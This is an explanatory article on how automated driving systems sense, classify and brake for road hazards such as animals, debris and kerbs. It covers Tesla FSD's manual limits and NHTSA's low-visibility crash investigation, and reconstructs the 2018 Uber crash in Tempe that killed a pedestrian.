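# Which road hazards automated driving systems detect, and which they miss: animals, debris and physical road edges

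## How a driving system detects a hazard

Many new cars can steer and brake for long stretches without help from the driver, and in several cities cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both use sensors and software to find other vehicles, people, obstacles and the edges of the road early enough to slow down or steer clear. Makers design these systems mainly to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and lane markings, which cars encounter constantly. A deer, a ladder fallen from a lorry, a chain across a driveway or a low concrete kerb is rarer or harder to detect. When a car hits one of these, it is often unclear at first whether the sensors missed the object or the software filtered it out.

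### Who must catch a missed hazard

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, defines the six levels usually used to classify these systems. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 5 the system can drive wherever a typical human driver could. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still takes its definitions from that text.

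The important boundary for missed hazards is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and takes over when necessary. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving without human supervision and is called an automated driving system. At Levels 3 and 4, it drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions its maker designed it for.

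Object and event detection and response is the engineers' term for noticing, recognising and reacting to things on and near the road. A Level 2 system does a limited part of this work, and the driver must do the rest. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that if you have to pay attention, you are still driving. SAE International accepts that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events. A Level 2 car that heads for a mattress in the road without braking may therefore be working as its maker intended, and the driver has to notice the mattress and respond.

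A supervising driver may not be a reliable safeguard. People need time to perceive a problem and move their hands and feet. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that when automation works well for a while, drivers soon trust it too much and react more slowly. Drivers are therefore likely to be less prepared for an object the system misses if it usually performs well.

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over when the system issues a request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. An object that the system does not detect triggers no request, so the person may not notice it either. At Levels 4 and 5, the occupants are passengers, and the system must also bring the car to a safe stop by itself when it cannot continue.

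The automation levels describe how the maker intends the driver and the system to share the driving, so a car at a higher level does not necessarily detect more. The levels also leave out automatic emergency braking, which brakes briefly without the driver when it predicts a collision with a type of object it is designed to respond to. A car at any level may have it.

### What the sensors measure

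A camera records colour, texture and lettering, which makes it the best sensor for identifying objects. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from the geometry of the image. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* notes that objects can appear nearer or farther away than they are. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems for cameras, including glare, low sun, raindrops on the lens and loss of contrast in fog.

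Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that comes back after 400 nanoseconds has hit something 60 metres away. Millions of pulses build a three-dimensional cloud of points, day or night. But the sensor scans in layers with gaps between them, and it detects dark or mirror-like surfaces poorly, as *AD²* (2026) points out. A thin or low object can fall largely between two layers. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses and leave fewer points in the cloud.

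Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects them. It also uses the shift in the returning wave's frequency (the Doppler effect) to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding, which a camera can only estimate. Radar works equally well in the dark. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar as very good in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and both cameras and lidar as poor, so adding lidar to a camera may help less in bad weather than expected. Intense rain does shorten radar's range, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021).

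Radar's main weakness is its coarse picture, which makes it hard for software to tell a tyre from an animal. Metal reflects radar strongly while wood is almost transparent to it, according to *AD²*, and a drink can on the road is enough to cause false braking in some systems. Radio waves also bounce off tunnel walls and guard rails and reach the sensor indirectly, which produces "ghost" objects where there is nothing. Most makers of automated driving systems combine all three sensors so that one can compensate for another's weaknesses, but Tesla relies on cameras alone.

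Radar detects stationary objects, but its software often discounts them so that the car doesn't brake for every bridge or overhead sign. To a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a stopped lorry, a manhole cover, a bridge and a sign above the lanes straight ahead all approach at 30 metres per second, so radar cannot distinguish them by speed. It could distinguish them by height, but ordinary car radars have a narrow vertical field of view and measure height badly.

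Scholtes and Eckstein explain that software therefore tends to neglect stationary detections, especially from objects it has not previously tracked in motion. They cite drives by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, which looked for cases where automatic emergency braking intervened and the human driver did not. Overhead structures triggered two of ten such events. A plastic container and a metal plate on the road caused two needless brakings during the same drives.

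Owners' manuals describe the resulting limits. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, from the manual of a 2022 Ram truck, warns about cases where the vehicle ahead changes lane and uncovers a stopped one. The adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from traffic in front, will not react because it never detected the stopped vehicle moving. Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor*, written for an older model, rules out braking for people, animals and stationary objects. Finer "imaging" radar may ease the problem by giving better information on shape and height. Height information alone would not solve it, because low metal objects that a car could safely drive over also return strong echoes.

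### From sensing to braking

The steps from raw sensor readings to braking can be grouped into four stages. If a wooden pallet is lying in a motorway lane at night, for example, the system has to sense it, recognise it, judge it dangerous and act on it.

The system can sense the pallet only if at least one sensor returns a signal that stands out from the background. The radar echo is weak because the pallet is wooden. The lidar may collect a few points from it, and the camera can capture only what the headlights reach. If none of these signals rises above the noise, later software cannot detect the pallet.

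The software first groups neighbouring readings into one object and tracks it over time, repeatedly predicting its position and comparing the prediction with the new measurement. It then tries to assign the object to a trained category, such as "car" or "pedestrian", which it has learned from labelled examples. The pallet may well fit no category. Scholtes and Eckstein distinguish errors of existence (a missed or invented object), state (a wrong position or speed) and class (a wrong category).

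The system then judges whether the pallet is dangerous, which depends on whether it lies in the car's path and whether the car could pass over it unharmed. SAE International gives an example in which a driverless car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote employee looks through the car's cameras, identifies an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The sensors detected the bag, but the system overestimated the danger. If it had instead underestimated the danger of a solid object, the car would have hit it.

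Finally, the system must act. It may brake too late or too gently, or not brake at all because its maker has left that kind of object to the driver. Hard braking is not always the right response. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, gave Popular Science the example of a small foam cooler that falls off a truck on a busy highway. If a car brakes hard to avoid the cooler, the vehicle close behind may hit the car and perhaps cause a pile-up.

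A failure at any of these stages can end in the same collision, but the remedies differ. If a car's sensors measured a pallet accurately and its software classed the pallet as harmless, a better sensor would not have prevented the crash. Investigators therefore need the car's internal records as well as the wreckage. In its letter to Tesla about nine crashes in glare, fog, dust and similar conditions, NHTSA asks separately for the greatest distance at which the system detects an object and the greatest distance at which it classifies one.

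Errors in one stage also affect later stages. The conventional design uses separate modules, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each module works from the output of the one before it, so the planner cannot independently detect a perception failure. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fatal Tesla crash in which the perception software misidentified the side of a white trailer as sky, and every later module operated as if the road were clear.

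### Named objects, filled space and the limits of the road

Software can represent the surroundings as a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and label, and commonly a box around it. The list is compact, and the labels help with prediction, since a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a litter bin, may step out. But as Kapse observes, the detector usually passes on only a box and a label, so the planner loses context that might have helped it. An object without a suitable label may never enter the list. Long or irregular things, such as walls and hanging chains, also fit poorly into boxes.

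The alternative, known as occupancy prediction, is to divide the surroundings into small volumes and estimate which of them contain something. The pallet then appears as a filled patch in the lane even if the software cannot identify it, provided a sensor detects it. This gives the planner less information, because a cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size fill the same volumes. A system can use both representations, with the object list supplying likely movements and the occupancy estimate covering objects missing from the list.

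The car must also work out its drivable space, the surface it can physically drive on. It has three main sources of information about the road's edges, which differ in what the car can learn from them.

Cameras easily detect painted lines when they are fresh, and lane-keeping functions rely heavily on them. But a line only marks where traffic should go. It can lead towards a wall, and snow, wear or road works can hide it or make it wrong.

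Lidar can measure the change in height at hard road edges such as kerbs, walls and barriers. Scholtes and Eckstein note that the strong radar echoes from guard rails running parallel to the road can help to outline the driving area. These echoes also cause some of the false detections described above. A kerb rises only a little above the road, so it is a small target for the sensors.

The third source is a stored map. According to Popular Science, Waymo and Zoox, two American driverless taxi operators, send people to drive the streets before opening a service and record lane dividers, stop signs and crosswalks in three dimensions. The map remains usable in fog and covers areas beyond the range of any sensor. It becomes inaccurate as soon as somebody moves a barrier, so the cars keep checking for changes.

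When a driving system loses one source of information, it can rely on others for a while. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. Where the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system continues by using its other sensors, a digital map and the vehicle ahead. It asks the human to take over only if the lines stay hard to see for longer. This is sensible as long as the map is up to date and the vehicle ahead is going the right way. Conflicting information is harder to handle, such as when a lane line leads into a barrier. If the software gives the line priority, the car can steer into a barrier that its own sensors have measured.

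### End-to-end networks

Some systems use an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data, usually with the car's recent motion and intended route, directly into a path or driving commands without building an explicit list of objects. In 1989, the research vehicle ALVINN used a small neural network to turn a coarse camera image and laser distances into a steering direction. Thirty years later, Yurtsever and colleagues still found only limited demonstrations on real city streets. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has moved over the past decade from separate modules towards end-to-end models, and that companies such as Wayve now run them on public roads.

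A network may learn to steer around an unusual hazard, such as a pallet, without having a category for it, if the human drivers in its training data steered around all sorts of obstacles. But good drivers seldom come close to crashing, so recordings of them contain few failures or recoveries. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) treats this shortage as a central problem. The recordings show the path the driver took but rarely a slightly different path that would have ended in a collision.

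End-to-end design also makes failures harder to trace. The system still has to do the work of all four stages, but it may not produce separate outputs that show which stage went wrong. Some networks produce a map of occupied space or a traffic forecast as a by-product. Gagvani and colleagues regard these as clues to what the network has picked up, but not as much evidence of how it chose its path.

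They therefore examined the internals of a small research model with one camera. They broke its internal activity down into simpler features, then edited the input images, for example by changing a traffic light, and watched which features responded. Strengthening single features changed the planned braking or steering in predictable ways. They also varied the image, the route and the car's past motion independently. The image by itself accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other two inputs. The remaining two thirds or so came from the route and the past motion. The proportions may be quite different in a commercial system, but the result is a reason not to assume that an obstacle influenced the path just because it was in the picture.

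### False alarms and stopping distance

Sensor readings are uncertain, so a driving system can't react to all of them. Its software sets a threshold for how strong an echo must be, or how high the network's confidence must be, before a reading counts as an object. A lower threshold raises the detection rate, the share of real hazards that the system finds, but also produces more false alarms, reactions to hazards that are not there.

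*SAFERad* (2025) tested four filter thresholds on recorded radar data. Only a very mild filter kept more of the safety-critical points, and such filters tend to produce many false positives. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) evaluates a filter that removes spurious moving returns, or clutter. The filter found almost 80% of the clutter but wrongly discarded 14% of the returns from real moving objects. Other returns from the same object usually survived, so the object was not lost, but a small object that yields only one or two returns could be lost entirely.

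Even a tiny error rate adds up over a journey. A system that checked the road ahead ten times a second and wrongly reported an obstacle once in 10,000 checks would make 36,000 checks an hour and raise, on average, between three and four false alarms. If each led to hard braking, the car would endanger the traffic behind it, and few people would keep the function switched on. Designers can require several consecutive detections before the car brakes. This works very well against random errors, but less well against false readings from a guard rail or a bridge, which can repeat many times in a row.

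Waiting for confirmation also uses up road. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration under braking. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, and the second is the distance it covers while slowing to a standstill. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 7 m/s², the car travels 15 m before it begins to slow and about 64 m afterwards, or about 79 m in all. Three extra checks at ten per second would add 9 m. If the car leaves the reaction to a driver who needs 1.5 s, the total rises to about 109 m.

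In that half second, the system must recognise the hazard and decide to brake, and the brakes must engage. If the system first registers the pallet at 50 m, only 35 m remain when braking starts, and the car hits it at about 20 m/s, or 73 km/h. At half the original speed, the car would need only 24 m to stop, so a detection distance that is ample in a town can be far too short on a motorway.

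## What Tesla tells drivers its system may miss

Carmakers use the owner's manual to tell drivers what a car is likely to miss. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that works on city streets as well as motorways. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of Tesla's manual for the Netherlands, covers the hazards that the driver must still handle. The manual matters more in Europe because the file behind FSD's Dutch approval remains sealed, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

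### The limits in the European manual

| Hazard | Tesla's warning | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other road users | FSD may not always detect them or react appropriately | Detecting or reacting |
| Animals on the road or coming onto it | The same wording | Detecting or reacting |
| Debris | FSD may drive too fast for it, and the driver may have to intervene | Reacting |
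| Construction zones | The driver may have to intervene | Not stated |
| Objects hidden from the cameras or outside their coverage | FSD may be unable to detect them | Detecting |
| Low light, rain, snow, fog or direct sun | Performance can fall significantly | Not stated |

For people and animals, the phrase "detect or appropriately react" covers every stage from sensing to braking, so drivers can't learn from it whether FSD tends to fail to detect a deer or to detect it and keep driving. They also can't assume the car will brake for an animal just because it appears on the car's display.

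Tesla lists debris with ice, fog and poor road surfaces as conditions in which the car may drive at the wrong speed, and lists it again among situations where the driver may need to intervene. Tesla doesn't say in either warning that the system may fail to detect debris, although its general warning about hidden or distant objects could cover a plank or a tyre. Tesla gives no reason for its warning about construction zones. The problem could be that the cameras miss a misplaced cone or that the software misreads a temporary lane.

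Tesla's list doesn't show which hazards FSD is most likely to miss. Pedestrians come first, though they are among the objects that makers train their systems hardest to find. The page has no entry for kerbs, barriers, poles or gates, but that doesn't mean FSD can handle them. It also gives no object sizes, detection distances or speeds, and doesn't say how often failures occur. Tesla adds that the list covers only a fraction of the possible situations, and that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal.

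### Older warnings about stationary objects and lane lines

Tesla is more specific about its older functions. Its *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* for the Model 3 covers Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed and following distance, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

Tesla warns that its cruise control may not brake, especially above 80 km/h, when the vehicle in front moves out of the way and reveals something stationary or slow. Tesla does not explain the 80 km/h figure, but stopping distances suggest why speed matters. At 80 km/h, a car following two seconds behind another is 44 m back. If the leading car swerves at the last moment, the following car has roughly that distance left, and it needs about 46 m to stop (with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 7 m/s²). At 120 km/h the gap grows to 67 m but the stopping distance grows to 96 m, so the car would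 hit a stationary obstacle even if the system recognised it at once.

Tesla also warns that its cruise control may slow down for vehicles or objects that do not exist or are in another lane. The company describes the function as a convenience, not a way to avoid collisions.

Tesla warns that Autosteer "is not designed to, and will not" steer around an object that sticks out partly into the lane. It also warns that Autosteer may fail to stop for an object that blocks the lane completely. Drivers can learn the first limit once and remember it, but they have no way to predict when Autosteer will fail to stop.

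Tesla warns that Autosteer may misjudge lane lines when they are very worn, when old markings remain visible beside new ones, or when road works have moved them. Strong shadows and seams in the road surface can cause the same error. In several of these cases, the camera works properly and records a real line on the road, but it is the wrong line to follow. Tesla tells drivers not to use Autosteer in construction zones, but with FSD it warns only that they may have to intervene there.

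Tesla's clearest warnings about physical obstacles concern parking, and they name specific shapes and materials. Its warnings for Summon, which moves the car at low speed without anyone at the wheel, state that the Model 3 cannot detect obstacles that are lower than the bumper, very narrow or hanging from a ceiling. Tesla also warns that Smart Summon may not stop for some kerbs, and that Autopark, which steers into parking spaces, is less reliable when the kerb isn't made of stone. These warnings don't directly apply to FSD, which has different software and views the road from farther away.

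### How other makers put it

The Ram and Volvo manuals in the previous section contain similar warnings, so Tesla is not unusual in leaving stationary objects to the driver. But Volvo and Ram say their systems will not react in certain cases, while Tesla mostly says FSD "may not always" respond.

Part of the reason is that FSD does much more than those systems. But a flat exclusion is easier for a driver to act on. Someone driving the Volvo knows that it will never brake for a person, so the driver must always do it. An FSD driver may watch the car stop for hundreds of pedestrians and must still be ready for the one it misses, which gets harder as the driver comes to trust the system.

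Tesla filed safety recall 23V838 after an investigation of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance package. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded in the filing that Autopilot's controls may in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. NHTSA adds that drivers can foreseeably stop paying attention as a result, which leads to avoidable crashes.

FSD has a driver monitoring system, but Tesla warns that it may fail to alert an inattentive driver. Even attentive drivers who notice fog or a low sun can't tell how much of the scene it hides from the car's cameras, and monitoring them doesn't solve this. A driver with the sun visor down may have a fair view of the road while the camera records mostly glare.

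### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

A camera still produces images in blinding sun, and the software may mistake a washed-out image for an empty road. Tesla's degradation detection is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver, who can then take over. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone.

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). It covered about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. At that point NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

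On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raised the number of vehicles to 3,203,754 by including newer model years. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death. NHTSA had also narrowed the alleged defect to the failure of degradation detection to recognise that the system was impaired and to warn the driver appropriately.

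Under NHTSA's definition, the alleged defect is that the Level 2 system leaves the driver unaware that it can no longer detect what is ahead. A car that missed a vehicle in fog but warned its driver in good time would not show this defect.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Vehicles are among the most common objects a car encounters, and every driving system is trained to recognize them. FSD therefore failed either to sense the vehicle or to keep tracking it as it faded from the image, and training on more categories of object would not have helped.

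The late alerts left drivers few options. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react needs about 109 m to stop, as calculated in the previous section. At that speed the car covers 109 m in 3.6 s, so a driver alerted less than 3.6 s before reaching a stationary obstacle cannot stop in time. The driver could still brake to soften the impact, or steer away if there is room.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its official report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began to develop an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which does not mean that it would have prevented them. Tesla did not claim any effect on the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

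The agency also suspects more than nine crashes. Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened a separate inquiry into numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the event. At the time of the upgrade, investigators were examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Even with a complete count, calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far the cars have driven with FSD engaged, and in how much fog or glare.

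### What the regulator asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests. The agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is one of the figures needed to calculate the missing rate. It also asked how FSD performs in clear and well-lit air, in fog, in smoke, and in glare or direct sunlight. For each condition, Tesla was to state the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object, the maximum distance at which it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Where visibility can vary within a condition, as it does with the density of fog, Tesla was to state the level at which each figure applies.

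A car's safe speed can depend on whether it brakes when it detects an object or waits until it has classified it. Suppose a system in fog detects an object at 60 m but cannot classify it until 30 m. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the car could stop in time from about 92 km/h if it braked on detection, but only from about 62 km/h if it waited for the classification. Tesla's European manual gives no such figures and warns only that low visibility can significantly degrade performance.

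NHTSA also asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. Tesla must describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise, in which the driver would get no warning.

Two of NHTSA's requests concern false alarms. One asks for the threshold at which Tesla's system detects degradation, and for the numbers of correct and false detections. The other asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, and whether any of them made the system more likely to miss real hazards. In 2024, Tesla also changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert annoys people less when it is wrong, but a driver looking elsewhere is also less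 likely to notice it. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety.

The agency then quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the system has. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the manual. When a user asked about texting at the wheel, Musk replied that it was possible, depending on the surrounding traffic. Drivers who believe such statements have less reason to watch for the limits that the manual describes. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess how well its customers understand those limits.

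Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's information requests. The *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes and on Tesla's modifications to the system. Tesla's answer on detection and classification distances was still due on 12 August.

The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and Tesla had not issued a safety recall over the alleged defect. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering analysis as the usual step before a recall, but NHTSA can also close the case without a recall. Marquette's (2026) *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* explains that if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to act, a panel would decide whether to force a recall.

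### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Tesla maintains that better software can overcome the weaknesses of cameras. In April 2025 it told investors it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA, Tesla described this as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the image sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, in which bright areas may have lost detail. That could well help against a low sun, but it may help less in fog or dust, where light from the vehicle ahead scatters before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has requested a technical description of the feature, the test results and a list of the cars that have it, and has asked whether it would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

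*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese motoring account's AI-written summary of public information, reports Musk's view that additional sensors can contradict one another, which confuses the system and creates more risk than using a single type of sensor. According to the same summary, Tesla also tried its own high-precision radar in some Model S and Model X cars but gave it up because it added more noise than useful signal. In November 2026 the company released version 15 of FSD, which changed how the system chooses speeds in bad weather. Slowing down in fog is sensible whatever sensors a car has, because it shortens the stopping distance, but the system has to recognise the fog first.

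Critics blame the crashes on Tesla's removal of radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the camera-only system essentially blind in glare, fog and dust, a stronger claim than NHTSA's finding that performance degrades significantly. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) focuses on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave NHTSA the document during the first investigation, and in July the agency requested related emails, test records and safety assessments. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. Only the document's contents could show whether Tesla's engineers believed radar would have prevented crashes like these, though its title is suggestive.

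快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which draws on Electrek, repeats earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Musk also reportedly conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would work better than cameras alone, but insisted that no good enough radar existed. Such radars have since become common, which weakens that objection.

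There is a strong case that radar would help in the crashes where FSD lost or never detected a moving vehicle ahead. The case is weaker for a stopped car or a person standing still. Lidar, which many Chinese carmakers have added as a backup, would less obviously help in fog or dust.

Conflicting sensors are a real engineering problem, as Musk says, and the false braking described in the previous section is one form of it. But a conflict can also be a sign that a sensor has failed. If the radar detects a vehicle 50 m ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them may be faulty, and the system can slow down or alert the driver. A system with only cameras has to detect from the images themselves that they have become unreliable.

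## The pedestrian whom Uber's test car could not classify (Tempe, 2018)

An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her more than five seconds before hitting her. In the FSD crashes in fog and glare, by contrast, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own automated driving system. Uber intended the system to drive mapped routes by itself (Level 4), but it was still in development, so a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, describes Herzberg as the first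 pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle.

### From first detection to impact

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the system's records. The table below is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to km/h. "Other" was Uber's label for an unknown object.

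| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
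| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 107 m away. At 72 km/h it needed about 39 m to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples. The lidar detected her 0.4 s later. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

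At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 s she had walked further into the lane, so the plan no longer worked. The system determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not prevent it within its braking limits. It took no action for a second, then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit her at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 s after the impact. The car had already slowed somewhat, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

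Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* puts the first detection at about 6 s before impact and the decision that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 s. These slightly different figures are the NTSB's preliminary findings, which its final report replaced.

### How a new label erased her movement

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the investigation's public file, explains how the software predicted movement. After labelling an object, the software assigned it a likely goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software then generated possible paths from this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions).

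Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

A small example shows what this cost. Herzberg was crossing almost at right angles to the car's path, and radar's Doppler shift reveals very little about sideways movement. The software had to work out her crossing speed from successive positions. Green estimates that she walked at 1.9 m/s, while the road widths in the NTSB's report suggest about 1.7 m/s. At the lower speed, she was 6.6 m to the left of the point of impact 3.9 s before the crash, and 4.9 m to the left one second later. Her crossing speed was therefore

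v = (6.6 m − 4.9 m) / 1 s = 1.7 m/s

At that speed she would cover the remaining 4.9 m in 2.9 s. The car, about 58 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, would also reach that point in 2.9 s. Software that has both positions can predict the collision.

If the software discards the first position, it has only the object's latest position, 4.9 m to the left. Whether it then assumes the object is stationary or is a vehicle following the left lane, it predicts that the car will pass well clear, with a gap of 4.9 m.

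A very short position history also gives an unreliable estimate of speed. In a tenth of a second, Herzberg moved only 17 cm. If each measured position could be wrong by 10 cm, two readings a tenth of a second apart could give any speed from about −0.3 to 3.7 m/s. Over a full second, the same errors would change the result by at most 0.2 m/s. The software lost the history it needed each time it switched labels, which it did several times between 3.8 and 2.7 s before impact.

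The lost tracking history doesn't fully explain the software's wrong predictions. It classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 s before impact, and in that time she walked nearly 2 m across the road. The software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to a cyclist's usual goal than to her recorded movement, although the NTSB notes that the prediction also depended on other factors, which the agency does not list.

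The correct label might have been enough to save Herzberg. Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but it could predict their path from their observed speed as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. The NTSB partly attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it says the lack of a crosswalk limited path prediction, which is a separate problem from classification. The combined outline of a person and a bicycle may also have made her harder to classify.

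Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians. Uber trained its operators to watch for them but did not design the software to account for them.

### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert them when the second began.

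Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay to guard against false alarms. The car covered nearly 19 m in that second.

If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

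The delay probably made only a small difference in Tempe. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact 1.2 s before the collision. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 56 km/h, because the brakes would still have been building up force. If the software had been allowed to increase braking at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

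An earlier correct prediction would have helped far more. The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 s before the crash. Braking at 3.5 m/s², half of Uber's limit, would have stopped it in about 65 m, including the distance travelled while the braking built up.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could respond to pedestrians, unlike the older Volvo radar described earlier, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brakes also could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

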